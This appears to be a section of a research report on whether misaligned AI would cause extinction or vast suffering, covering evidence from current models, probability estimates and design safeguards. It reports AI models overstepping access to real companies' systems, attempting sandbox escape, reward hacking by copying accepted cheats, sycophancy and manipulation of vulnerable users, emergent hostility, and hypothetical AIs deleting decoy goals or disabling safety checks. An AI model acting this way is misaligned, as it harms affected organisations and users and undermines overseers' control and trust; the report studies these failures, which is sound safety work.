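In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Each happened during a cybersecurity exercise in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Anthropic identified two forms of misalignment. The models were reckless in that they kept trying to complete the task even when this could do harm, and their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. Anthropic found no sign that they had any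 goal beyond the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the record, editing the evidence to make it more obvious that the model was acting in the real world. Mythos 5 then acknowledged more readily that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often.

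The affected companies had the same role as humans in the paperclip scenario. They stood between a model and its goal, though the models had nothing against them. But a wholly indifferent system wouldn't need to persuade itself that nobody real was involved, and proof that somebody was wouldn't make it stop. The incidents look more like the models had a weak concern that usually didn't keep them from pursuing the task. If so, the incidents support Christiano's view that training can leave a little care behind, and also show how little protection that care may give. It is also possible that the models' stated reasons had little to do with what they did, since Anthropic found weak evidence that what Mythos 5 wrote didn't always match its internal state.

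In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how models behave in groups. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each working on programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade code written to get past that test, but an honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

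When agents running one of OpenAI's models worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated.

Agents may have copied cheats because they took the word "accepted" as permission, or simply because the record showed them how to pass a test that honest code couldn't. There is evidence for both. A single sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents, who had nothing to copy, to cheat. But many agents also copied cheats that were marked as rejected in the record.

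An automated check accepted the work in these teams without any person's approval, and the agents went along with the cheating even though their instructions from humans forbade it. This fits the sceptic's picture of a goal that attaches to the recorded result. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the picture doesn't describe every model. The cheating also didn't reliably last. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record), but in networks of 256 agents where cheating had spread widely, none of the 3,055 agents who went on to a second problem cheated on it.

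### Models that pursue approval

People have a larger role when an AI is scored on their approval. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

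Developers combine several reward signals to score a model's answers during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Because the update combined several changes, the episode doesn't measure the effect of the buttons alone.

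OpenAI's checks mostly missed the problem. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive feedback from users. OpenAI was therefore relying partly on the same kind of approval that had caused the problem in training.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly towards everyone else. The AI in the essay on *The Policy* does something similar when it surveys only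 happy people, since both AIs raise a score by treating people according to how they will answer.

These are the clearest examples of models whose training made people part of what the objective measured, and no one died or disappeared in any of them. This is weak evidence about whether a more powerful AI would keep people alive, because ChatGPT had no way to replace its users with other creatures that would give it a thumbs-up more often.

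Researchers have already replaced humans with models in training. The users in the 2024 experiment were language models, and a reward model stood in for the labellers during most of GPT-2's training in OpenAI's 2019 project. Developers do this because asking people about every answer would be slow and expensive, and training works well enough without it. A model that comes to want approval under these conditions has mostly been rewarded by imitations of humans. The sceptic and the pessimist disagree about whether it would then want approval from people, from imitations, or from whatever produces the highest score. Its behaviour in training would look much the same in each case.

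### Models that turn hostile to people

Training sometimes produces open hostility. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans. When users in the training examples instead asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the hostility didn't appear. The flawed code was similar in both cases, so the model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write it.

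OpenAI researchers later found a pattern of activity inside such models that they linked to a "toxic persona", and a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore the model. In a related case, Puri and Prakash turned reward models towards harmful advice with a thousand examples. On the persona explanation, a model that has read about many characters can start playing a bad one. *AI 2027* suggests that the same mechanism explains why themes from science fiction appear in the behaviour of real AIs.

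This is the best evidence from trained models that an AI's failures could be aimed at people. A goal drawn at random from all possible goals would hardly ever involve enslaving humans, but stories about AI often involve it. The same evidence is much weaker support for the claim that an AI would carry out such a goal. The models answered questions, only sometimes with hostility, and nobody showed that they had a lasting plan. The AI characters they borrow from also want different things. A machine that wants to rule over people needs them alive, while one that wants revenge for how it was treated might kill them or keep them alive to suffer.

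A model can also become more dangerous without becoming hostile. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of a cyberattack and tested eight of its standard models, none of which carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in grading carried it out in 38% of runs. Its training had rewarded it for getting results by forbidden means, and the test did not require it to dislike anyone.

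### How far this predicts a superintelligence

These results count against the argument from simplicity. The failures involve passing tests, pleasing users and playing villains, which all come directly from how developers train models or what they train them on. None resembles a wish to count grains of sand. However, researchers look mainly where they expect problems, and a programming test would give a model little chance to show an odd preference about sand.

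These numbers are a poor basis for predicting how a future system will behave. One OpenAI model went from cheating 7% of the time to almost always when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, without being retrained. Rates also change quickly between versions. In another of Anthropic's simulations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to break out of its restricted environment in about 60% of runs, and its successor in none. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed this behavior in Mythos 5, and the company says that designing tests that represent real use is still an open research problem.

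A superintelligence might also change its goals after training. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 starts with conflicting drives and can't tell which are its "real" goals and which are urges it would rather not have. It puts the question off and designs a successor whose purpose is to keep its options open. Its liking for approval survives, but an AI that thought harder about its goals might have dropped that liking, or might equally have decided that only a real person's approval counted. Greenblatt expects most AIs to end up dropping specific wishes about the people now alive.

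No experiment has given a model a free choice between a satisfied person and something easier to make that registers as one. That choice would decide whether people survived. Researchers could test a version of it in simulation, for example by letting a model replace its simulated users with more agreeable ones, but a model that recognised the test might choose differently when it had real power. The present evidence is most relevant to an AI not much stronger than today's models, because it couldn't make a convincing substitute for a person and would have to work with existing people.

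## How likely each outcome is and how much each should count

People who agree about what a given AI would do with humans can still disagree about which outcome to worry about most, because that also depends on how likely extinction and vast suffering are, how much worse one is than the other, and how much anyone can do to prevent each. Daniel ranked s-risks as the worst existential risks without taking their likelihood into account. Nobody has observed a superintelligence or an s-risk, so the published probabilities are judgements. Several come from informal comments whose writers called them guesses.

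### Guesses about probability

Sotala and Gloor describe s-risks as having "comparable severity and probability" to risks of extinction. In a 2018 essay, Gloor argued that each route to vast suffering may look unlikely, but there are many, and people tend to underestimate the chance of at least one of several unlikely events. For example, ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give almost a 10% chance that at least one occurs.

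In an online discussion of Daniel's talk, Christiano made a much lower guess, that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction. He doubted that most of the scenarios under discussion would lead to "optimized suffering", which is suffering that an agent produces on purpose and as efficiently as it can. Conflict was the only cause named that made sense to him, though he allowed that there might be causes nobody had thought of.

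The two estimates partly concern different things. Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of bad future:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population suffers so severely that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, more people at some point in time live mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same is true of everyone who will ever live.

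A galaxy in which nearly everyone is happy could still contain enough misery to count as an astronomical suffering outcome. Universes designed to produce pain are a much narrower category. DiGiovanni thinks s-risks could be a top priority but considers the worst of them much less likely than extinction. One could therefore accept Sotala and Gloor's comparison for s-risks as a whole and Christiano's for the narrower category.

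One commenter on *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* put the chance of catastrophe from a sign flip at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, then lowered it to about 1 in 30,000 after another commenter argued that developers would switch the AI off. The 1 in 30,000 figure covers the whole chain of events, including the bug itself. The second commenter assumed that a flip had already happened in an AI that starts training with no knowledge, and put the chance that it would then kill everyone before people noticed at less than one in a million. Tomasik's illustrative threshold for when concern about suffering does net harm was one in a million, so the answer to his question could depend on which guess is used.

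In 2022, Soares tried to cover the whole range of outcomes by estimating probabilities on a seven-step scale, which he credited largely to Rob Bensinger. The scale runs from strong utopia, in which at least 95% of the future's potential value is realised, through weak utopia, "pretty good", "conscious meh", "unconscious meh" and weak dystopia to strong dystopia. If humans build a misaligned superintelligence, he gives a 90% chance that the universe will largely lack conscious experience. The remaining 10% covers all the other outcomes, including both dystopias. He called his numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff".

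The 90% fits his view that consciousness is a fairly accidental result of how humans evolved. He imagines a time machine that produces a random series of actions, checks whether the universe has filled up with paperclips, and resets time if it hasn't. The history that survives would look like the work of a brilliant planner, with factories that defend themselves against attack, but nothing in the time machine thinks or feels. The example is a good argument that powerful optimisation doesn't require experience, but much weaker evidence about the AIs that developers will build, which learn from feedback, as animals do. If Sotala and Gloor are right that such an AI's workers might feel pain, some of Soares's 90% belongs in the dystopias.

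In his essay, Gloor also thinks that if humanity or its successors colonise space, a near-perfect future is about 40 times less likely than the wide range of futures with much less happiness. But he expects futures of almost unbroken misery to be very rare. In a comment on the essay, he added that extremely good futures seem much more likely than extremely bad ones, because a civilisation would aim for the good ones, while the bad ones require things to go wrong in very specific ways.

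| Who | Outcome | Estimate | What the estimate covers or assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Gloor | S-risks | Comparable to extinction | Includes futures in which only a fraction of people suffer |
| Christiano | S-risks | About 100 times less likely than extinction | He was thinking mainly of optimised suffering |
| A commenter on sign flips | Catastrophe from a flipped goal | About 1 in 30,000 | Includes the chance of the bug |
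| Another commenter on sign flips | A flipped AI kills everyone before people notice | Below 1 in a million | The flip has happened, in an AI that starts with no knowledge |
| Soares | A universe largely without experience | 90% | Humans have built a misaligned superintelligence |
| Gloor | A near-perfect future | About 40 times less likely than much less happy ones | Space colonisation happens |

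These figures are hard to combine with forecasts of deaths. Greenblatt's 25% for extinction assumes an AI takeover, and Levin's 29% includes outcomes in which a few people survive. A hundredth of either would be about a quarter of a percent, but neither forecaster made that calculation, and Christiano didn't offer his ratio for that purpose.

### When the less likely outcome matters more

The usual way to compare unequal risks is to multiply the badness of each outcome by its probability. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance and an s-risk is 100 times less likely, at 0.1%. If extinction counts as a loss of 1, its expected loss is 0.1. An s-risk 20 times as bad has an expected loss of only 0.02. The s-risk matters more only if it is more than 100 times as bad as extinction.

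This compares the sizes of the two problems. Someone deciding what to work on also needs to know how much their work would achieve. Christiano guessed that the practical measures available against s-risks were perhaps ten times less effective than those against extinction. With both of his figures, an s-risk would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad as extinction before working on it did more good. Other assumptions lead to very different thresholds:

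| The s-risk is less likely by a factor of | Share of the risk that the same work removes, compared with extinction | The s-risk must be worse by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same | 1 |
| 100 | Ten times as much | 10 |
| 100 | The same | 100 |
| 100 | A tenth | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | A tenth | 100,000 |

Christiano's best idea for a specific measure against s-risks was to make civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, but he thought most of that work, unlike alignment, could wait. He was keener on studying s-risks and looking for better measures, which he thought was worth some resources even for people who don't give suffering special weight.

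DiGiovanni gives reasons to expect work on s-risks to be more effective than Christiano guessed. Few people do this work, so the best opportunities are probably still available. Preventing AI from causing extinction may also require solving the whole alignment problem, whereas preventing the worst suffering may only require influencing some of an AI's preferences. But the work may be less neglected than it looks, because people who have never heard of s-risks may already be reducing them, for example by trying to make politics less polarised. These judgements depend on the ideas researchers have had so far, so they could change much faster than the underlying probabilities.

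A measure can also take little effort but be hard to get anyone to adopt. The commenter who gave 1 in 30,000 thought an extra hour spent reading the code would have caught OpenAI's sign error. The other commenter replied that lecturing machine-learning researchers about such errors would mostly convince them that people who worry about AI are crazy, and expected this to do more harm than good even if the risk really were 1 in 30,000.

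### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

The remaining number, how much worse an s-risk is than extinction, depends mostly on moral judgement. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, might give a universe full of happy lives a value of +1, an empty universe 0 and a universe equally full of miserable lives −1. Compared with the happy universe, extinction is then a loss of 1 and the miserable universe a loss of 2. The s-risk is only twice as bad as extinction, so if it is 100 times less likely, its expected loss is one-fiftieth as large.

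If suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness, the miserable universe has a value of −100 and loses 101, just enough to outweigh extinction. For someone who sees no value in creating happy people, extinction is bad because about eight billion people die, while a universe might contain 10²⁰ miserable lives. If one death is as bad as one such life, the s-risk is over ten billion times worse, and Christiano's factors of 100 and ten make almost no difference.

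Gloor calls a moral view downside-focused if, given the facts about the world, acting on it mainly means making bad things less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly means securing a very good future. The labels depend partly on facts because someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might still concentrate on preventing suffering if very good futures were unattainable. Gloor roughly estimates that a view becomes downside-focused when it gives preventing extreme suffering about 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as much weight as creating the best possible happiness.

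People hold downside-focused views for several reasons. Some believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. DiGiovanni also describes the Asymmetry, on which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Sotala and Gloor mention the old Buddhist and Epicurean idea that happiness is just the absence of suffering, so an empty universe lacks nothing. They also cite a study in which most of the seriously ill hospital patients surveyed rated some conditions, such as depending on a feeding tube, as worse than death. The patients were imagining these conditions, and people may judge them differently once they live with them, but the result suggests that most people accept that some lives are worse than none.

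Upside-focused and downside-focused views also rank mixed futures differently. If 99% of people flourished and 1% lived in constant misery, the result would generally rank close to paradise on an upside-focused view, and much nearer to a universe of suffering on a strongly downside-focused one. On either view, helping the 1% would still be worthwhile.

How much each outcome should count depends partly on whether the best possible experiences could be as intense as the worst. At present, severe pain is far easier to produce than great joy. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an evolutionary explanation. An animal can lose every chance of reproducing within minutes but can't improve its chances by a comparable amount in that time, so evolution made danger feel more urgent than opportunity. Minds with a different design might therefore feel joy as intense as the worst pain.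 In a discussion of this question, Christiano thought there was a good chance, perhaps over 25%, that good experiences could be produced as efficiently as bad ones. Another participant objected that pain alone is enough to make a human life terrible, while a good life needs much more than pleasure.

Gloor says that people with downside-focused views should never try to make extinction more likely, even if a strong version of their view seems to imply that extinction would be a relief. One reason is that they ought to cooperate with the many people who hold other views. He accepts that preventing deaths from a pandemic or nuclear war might not reduce s-risks, because extinction would prevent humans from colonising space. But he thinks there is at least an 80% chance that such a disaster would only delay colonisation, and the survivors might rebuild with worse values. An AI that caused extinction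 would probably colonise space itself and might fill it with suffering workers, so preventing extinction from AI often prevents s-risks as well.

### Very small chances of enormous harm

If an outcome is bad enough, even a tiny probability of it can dominate the calculation. The standard objection is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims to be God and threatens to torture an unimaginably large number of people unless you hand over $5. One commenter in the discussion of sign flips would give this a probability of about one in a million, because it is hard to make a million similar statements and be wrong only once, but still wouldn't pay. They thought it was equally unwise to act on a one-in-a-million chance of a sign flip if the number came only from a reluctance to give a smaller one.

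The commenter with the higher estimate replied that their number had a better basis, since a sign flip had already happened at a major AI company. That makes another bug more plausible, but it doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe more plausible. Someone else objected to the comparison itself, because people refuse to pay the mugger partly to avoid encouraging more threats, and that reason doesn't apply to a bug.

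DiGiovanni notes that some decision theorists consider it irrational to prioritize an arbitrarily small chance of a terrible outcome over a much more likely harm. He responds that s-risks might not be so improbable, since similar things have happened on a smaller scale, such as slavery and factory farming, and new technology could let people or AIs do them on a much larger one. This argument is stronger for suffering that is a by-product of an AI's work than for suffering caused by a flipped goal, which has far less precedent.

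*Beyond Existential Risk* describes how moral uncertainty can cause the same problem. Suppose you think the best use of resources is probably ten times as good as an ordinary one, but might be 1,000 times as good. Then you should also consider that it might be 100,000 times as good, or even ten billion. If each step multiplies the stakes by 100 and your confidence falls by a smaller factor, each step adds more to the total than the one before, and the total grows without limit. The paper applies this argument to very good futures, but it would also work for very bad ones. A person who gives some weight to ever more extreme views about suffering would end up following whichever view was the most extreme.

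Christiano thought a responsible treatment of moral uncertainty would usually lead people away from such conclusions. Part of the reason is that averaging across moral views can give very different results depending on which outcome is used as the unit. Suppose someone is evenly split between a view on which an s-risk is a million times as bad as extinction and a view on which the two are equally bad. If they count extinction as 1 on both views, the s-risk averages about 500,000. If they instead count the s-risk as 1 on both views, extinction averages about 0.5, so the s-risk is only twice as bad. The result changes even though their beliefs don't, because the views have no common unit, and *Beyond Existential Risk* reports that philosophers haven't agreed on how to choose one.

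Moral uncertainty can also support work on s-risks. DiGiovanni points out that severe suffering is bad according to most moral views, even though those views differ on what makes a future good. Preventing such suffering could therefore be a sensible choice for someone unsure which view is right, even if it is the top priority under few of them.

The opposing argument is that people should prevent extinction first and let their descendants decide the rest after long reflection. If those descendants conclude that suffering matters most, they can act on it then. Gloor objects that help is least needed in a future controlled by careful and compassionate people. He expects most of the suffering to occur in futures where such people have lost control and nobody could use what humanity had learned. He still gives the argument some weight, since later generations will know more and could discover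 reasons for concern that nobody has thought of.

### Futures in between

Choosing between extinction and suffering assumes that futures fall into a few distinct groups. Bostrom made a similar assumption when he proposed Maxipok, the rule of thumb that we should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", one that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule makes most sense if nearly all futures are either very good or close to worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy and argues against it.

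Its simplest counterexample involves a world government. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce the chance to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the whole future 5% less valuable. The paper splits an action's effect into two parts:

*change in expected value* = (*P*ₓ − *P*ᵦ)*K*ᵦ + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*ᵦ)

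*P* is the chance that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and *K* is the value of the future if it does. In the world government example, *K* starts at 1. Compared with doing nothing useful, the world government adds 0.01 × 1 in value by making humanity safer and subtracts 1 × 0.05 by making the future worse, so it does more harm than good overall. It would still be the better choice under maxipok because it raises *P*.

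The paper considers several defences of Dichotomy. One is that any decent civilisation will eventually discover what is good and pursue it, but an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Another is that value has a ceiling, so that a happy solar system would be almost as good as a future can get. But badness doesn't seem to have a comparable limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. If so, the possible harm from the roughly 10²² star systems within reach would far exceed the possible good, and even a one-in-10²² chance of all of them becoming hells would make humanity's survival bad on balance. The paper treats this as a reason to doubt the ceiling. It is also an extreme case of a tiny probability determining the result of an expected-value calculation.

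In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) reaches a related conclusion by focusing on how good the future could be. He describes near-perfect futures as fragile, partly because a future's value may be the product of several factors. If there were five factors and each went half as well as it could, humanity would achieve only about 3% of the possible value, even if it survived and avoided any hellish future.

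The strongest general argument against Dichotomy is that different groups may divide up space. Some might create flourishing societies, others might build temples to their god, and a few might torture people. The future could then have almost any value, depending on how much space each group controlled. If a future can contain any amount of suffering, the probability of an s-risk also depends on how much suffering counts as one, and Christiano's factor of 100 could be far too high for one threshold and far too low for another.

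An early agreement limiting how much of space cruel groups control could reduce suffering, even if it didn't prevent an s-risk or change humanity's chance of extinction. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settles one first could hold it indefinitely. If cruel groups were about to claim 2% of space and an agreement kept them to 1%, it might halve the suffering they caused.

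## Designing AI so that its failures do not produce vast suffering

Most people who work on alignment want to prevent extinction and secure a good future. They disagree about whether their work also makes vast suffering less likely. Some who doubt that it does have proposed ways to design AI so that, if it fails, it at least doesn't cause suffering on that scale.

### Whether alignment work lowers the risk

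DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks, partly because of near misses and the misuse of obedient AI, but he also gives reasons it might. An uncontrolled AI might run huge numbers of suffering computations to make and carry out its plans, and might start conflicts more readily. Solving alignment would prevent this and give people time to think about how to settle space.

A participant in an online discussion of AI safety argued that safety work makes extinction less likely but could increase the risk of vast suffering. Some futures in which an AI kills everyone would contain little suffering, because the AI would have no interest in minds and nobody would be left to fight it. If humanity survives, people or their AIs may spread sentient life through space, and some of it may suffer.

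Another participant replied by comparing AI development to throwing darts. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want. The rest of the board holds goals that vaguely resemble what people want, and some of those are terrible. A dart that misses the board is a goal like making paperclips, which scores zero because it creates neither happiness nor suffering. This participant expected obvious techniques to get the darts onto the board even if safety researchers did nothing, because every developer wants an AI that does as it is told. Better aim would then mostly move darts towards the bullseye. If most darts would otherwise miss the board, however, better aim could do harm by landing some of them on the terrible goals.

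The percentages below are made up, but they show how the two starting points differ:

| | Bullseye | Elsewhere on the board | Off the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most darts miss: before alignment work | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Most darts miss: after it | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Few darts miss: before alignment work | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Few darts miss: after it | 40% | 55% | 5% |

When few darts miss the board, the work cuts the chance of a dangerous near miss (a hit outside the bullseye) from 80% to 55%. When most darts miss the board, it raises that chance from 10% to 50%. Even then, the work might reduce suffering overall, because an AI that misses the board, such as a paperclip maximiser, could build workers that suffer. With these figures, the work reduces suffering if an average miss causes more than eight-ninths as much suffering as an average hit outside the bullseye.

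The first participant wasn't convinced, because goals vary continuously. If better aim is risky near the edge of the board, it might also be risky near the bullseye. An AI that cares more about sentience may create more sentient beings and give its rivals more to threaten. The participant who proposed the analogy acknowledged that it depended on the type of AI. An AI that hid its real goals during training could plausibly end up with a random goal, even if its developers had made a reasonable effort.

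The failures of language models described earlier suggest that developers now usually get an AI's goals close to the ones they intended, but they don't show how many of these near misses would lead to terrible outcomes. An AI with exactly the intended goals may not be safe either, for the reasons given in *The moral blind spot in AI governance*.

The two participants also disagreed about how to act when the effects are so uncertain. The one who had used the darts analogy imagined two teams preparing for a complicated board game. One studies the rules for an hour, and the other throws them away and watches television. The first team might choose a bad strategy, but it is still more likely to win. The other participant answered that planning needn't help when every action could do either great good or great harm. They agreed that some research is clearly worthwhile, such as studying what would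 happen if a sign flipped, but disagreed about how much of the field is that clearly worthwhile.

Gloor came to think that the question of whether AI safety as a whole reduces suffering mattered less than he had assumed, and that his institute had concentrated on it too much. The field is broad enough for people to choose the parts that do reduce suffering, so someone who fears near misses can support alignment along with work aimed specifically at the worst failures.

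AI designers can choose whether to give an AI human values in full. The participant who used the darts analogy thought safety researchers might eventually recommend against it, and Yudkowsky had already advised against it for the first powerful AIs.

### Yudkowsky's principle of separation

Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) proposes that an AI's design should be far from any design that would lead to an outcome worse than death. Two designs are close if a small change would turn one into the other. An AI that maximises *V*, a perfect formula for human values like the one in Tomasik's SignFlip, is therefore close to one that minimises it. The most effective threat against the AI is to bring about the future with the lowest *V*, and the formula can be used to identify that future.

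Developers can't keep an AI's design as far from ordinary existential risks as from outcomes worse than death, because any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if its internal limits failed. Yudkowsky compares this to a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 to get 34. A very similar calculator would give −34, but engineers don't worry much about that similarity and just try to prevent the error. Far fewer designs would produce outcomes worse than death, since most simple goals would lead an AI to kill everyone but do nothing worse. Developers can therefore try to avoid anything similar to those designs, which also gives some protection against mistakes nobody has foreseen.

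The principle mainly protects against AIs that seek out what humans consider worst. It does little to prevent the suffering workers and simulations that Sotala and Gloor describe, because an indifferent AI could create those without knowing anything about human values.

### The decoy and why an AI would delete it

One apparent solution is to give the AI the goal *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* is a decoy that makes some harmless event the worst possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular long number written on it, produced by applying a standard hash function to the word "Nopenopenope" and adding 17. If the sign of *U* flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Anyone blackmailing the AI would threaten to write the number rather than to hurt people.

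However, the AI would have a reason to delete *W*. Nobody is likely to write that number by chance, so it would appear only because *W* had made it important, either after a sign flip or when a blackmailer carried out a threat. The AI could therefore best keep the number from appearing by leaving *W* out of its successor's goal. A later flip would then lead to torment instead of paper, but the AI would accept this because *U* ranks the paper as worse. Agents usually have reason to preserve their goals, so Yudkowsky calls this a rare special case.

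He would fix the patch by choosing an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once without any interference, such as the formation of a crystal with a certain odd shape. If the AI deleted *W*, its successor wouldn't stop the crystal from forming, so the AI has a reason to keep *W*. Developers would also have to set the weight of *W* so that the AI made only a small effort to prevent these crystals and didn't neglect *V*.

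Getting the weights right could be difficult. Suppose one crystal would form naturally, a flip has a one-in-a-million chance, and a flipped AI would make 10²⁰ crystals. If every crystal counts equally, the AI deletes *W*, because it expects 10¹⁴ crystals with *W* and one without it. If only the first crystal counts, the AI keeps *W*, because this cuts the chance of any crystal existing from certainty to one in a million. But a flipped AI could then make one crystal and use all its other resources to minimise *V*. A workable decoy would have to give the first crystal extra weight and still make each later one count for more than the torment that the same resources could produce.

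### An AI that doesn't know what is worse than death

Yudkowsky prefers an early AI that never contains a full account of human values, especially of what is worse than death. This limited "Task AGI" would do particular jobs and avoid any other effects its operators hadn't approved. It would avoid torturing people because nobody had approved that effect, so it wouldn't need a description of torture. If its goal were reversed, it might cause as many unapproved effects as it could and kill everyone, but it wouldn't have the information to pick out anything worse.

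This rules out telling an early AI to learn everything that humans value, because an AI that can work out all of *V* can also work out which outcome *V* ranks lowest. The AI could still learn from labelled examples. The labellers would use the same "bad" label for death and for anything worse, so the AI wouldn't learn from the labels to tell them apart. Harms less serious than death would form one more category, which the AI would notice and describe to its operators. Yudkowsky warns that a simple error might still lead such an AI to the full *V*.

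The single label also has a disadvantage. If the AI had to choose between a quick death and a lifetime of torture for someone, its training would give it no reason to prefer the death.

### What language models already know

Developers have since done almost the opposite by training language models on human writing that includes accounts of torture and descriptions of hell. The models therefore already contain much of the information that Yudkowsky wanted to leave out. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that when models deceive, threaten or blackmail, they are reproducing ways in which humans treat one another. Little or no work published in 2025 and 2026 seems to discuss Yudkowsky's principle as a guide to designing language models.

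Developers might still apply part of it to a model's goals. A model can have a concept of torture without having a goal that ranks every outcome from best to worst. Reward models often learn from comparisons between answers, including which of two terrible answers is worse. Developers could drop these comparisons and give all terrible answers the same low score. When a sign error reversed OpenAI's training of GPT-2, the model produced the kind of text that labellers had been told was especially bad. If all terrible text had received the same low score, the reversed training might have had a less precise target.

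This would be weaker protection than Yudkowsky had in mind, because a model that understands the difference between death and torture could work out the ranking itself. Developers also want models to understand such differences so that the models can give sensible advice about danger. Restricting what an AI may do fits current practice better, since developers can limit an agent's permissions whatever it knows. But these limits can fail. In the incidents Anthropic reported, a set-up mistake gave its models internet access they weren't supposed to have.

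Experiments also suggest that a small change can turn a helpful model into a malicious one. Betley and colleagues found this when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists two later studies that used much milder training data. Anders Cairns Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in music, architecture and similar subjects, after which it gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on more than a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as writing poetry. The resulting model produced fantasies about establishing a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands.

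Small changes in training made both models malicious, even though neither was trying to bring about the worst possible future and nobody had flipped a sign. Under Yudkowsky's principle, developers should avoid designs that are this close to malicious ones.

Since the knowledge is hard to leave out, researchers have looked for ways to stop training from bringing out malicious behaviour. In one method, inoculation prompting, they train the model on examples that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. In a simple test, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction,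 the model answered in English but still used capitals.

The method can leave a back door, because prompts similar to the instruction may still bring out the trait. Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this problem by including some examples they were confident were safe, with varied ordinary prompts.

Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposes testing current AI systems for properties that could contribute to s-risks. The main concern is that advanced AIs might deliberately create suffering during a conflict. Such tests could show whether a model was becoming more dangerous in this respect, even if its developers couldn't remove knowledge from it.

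### Backup goals

Gloor calls a measure "fail-safe" if it would reduce the suffering caused by an AI that escapes control. One of his proposals is a backup goal, which would take over if the AI's main goal failed certain safety checks. It would be simpler and less ambitious than the main goal.

Suppose developers want an AI to fill space with happy minds, as in Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds. The AI could first build a thousand minds and check them for distress. If too many were distressed, it would stop building more and switch to the backup goal of looking after the existing minds.

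Gloor's main concern is whether the backup would take over in the right circumstances. In this example, an AI with a mistaken idea of happiness might use the same idea in its checks and find nothing wrong. It might also disable the checks to protect its main goal, as Yudkowsky's AI would delete the decoy. People with different values would also have to agree on the checks.

A modest backup goal could also make the AI behave like Gloor's paperclip protector, leaving it plenty of resources to run simulations that contain suffering. The backup goal would therefore need to limit the AI's use of resources or make it shut down.

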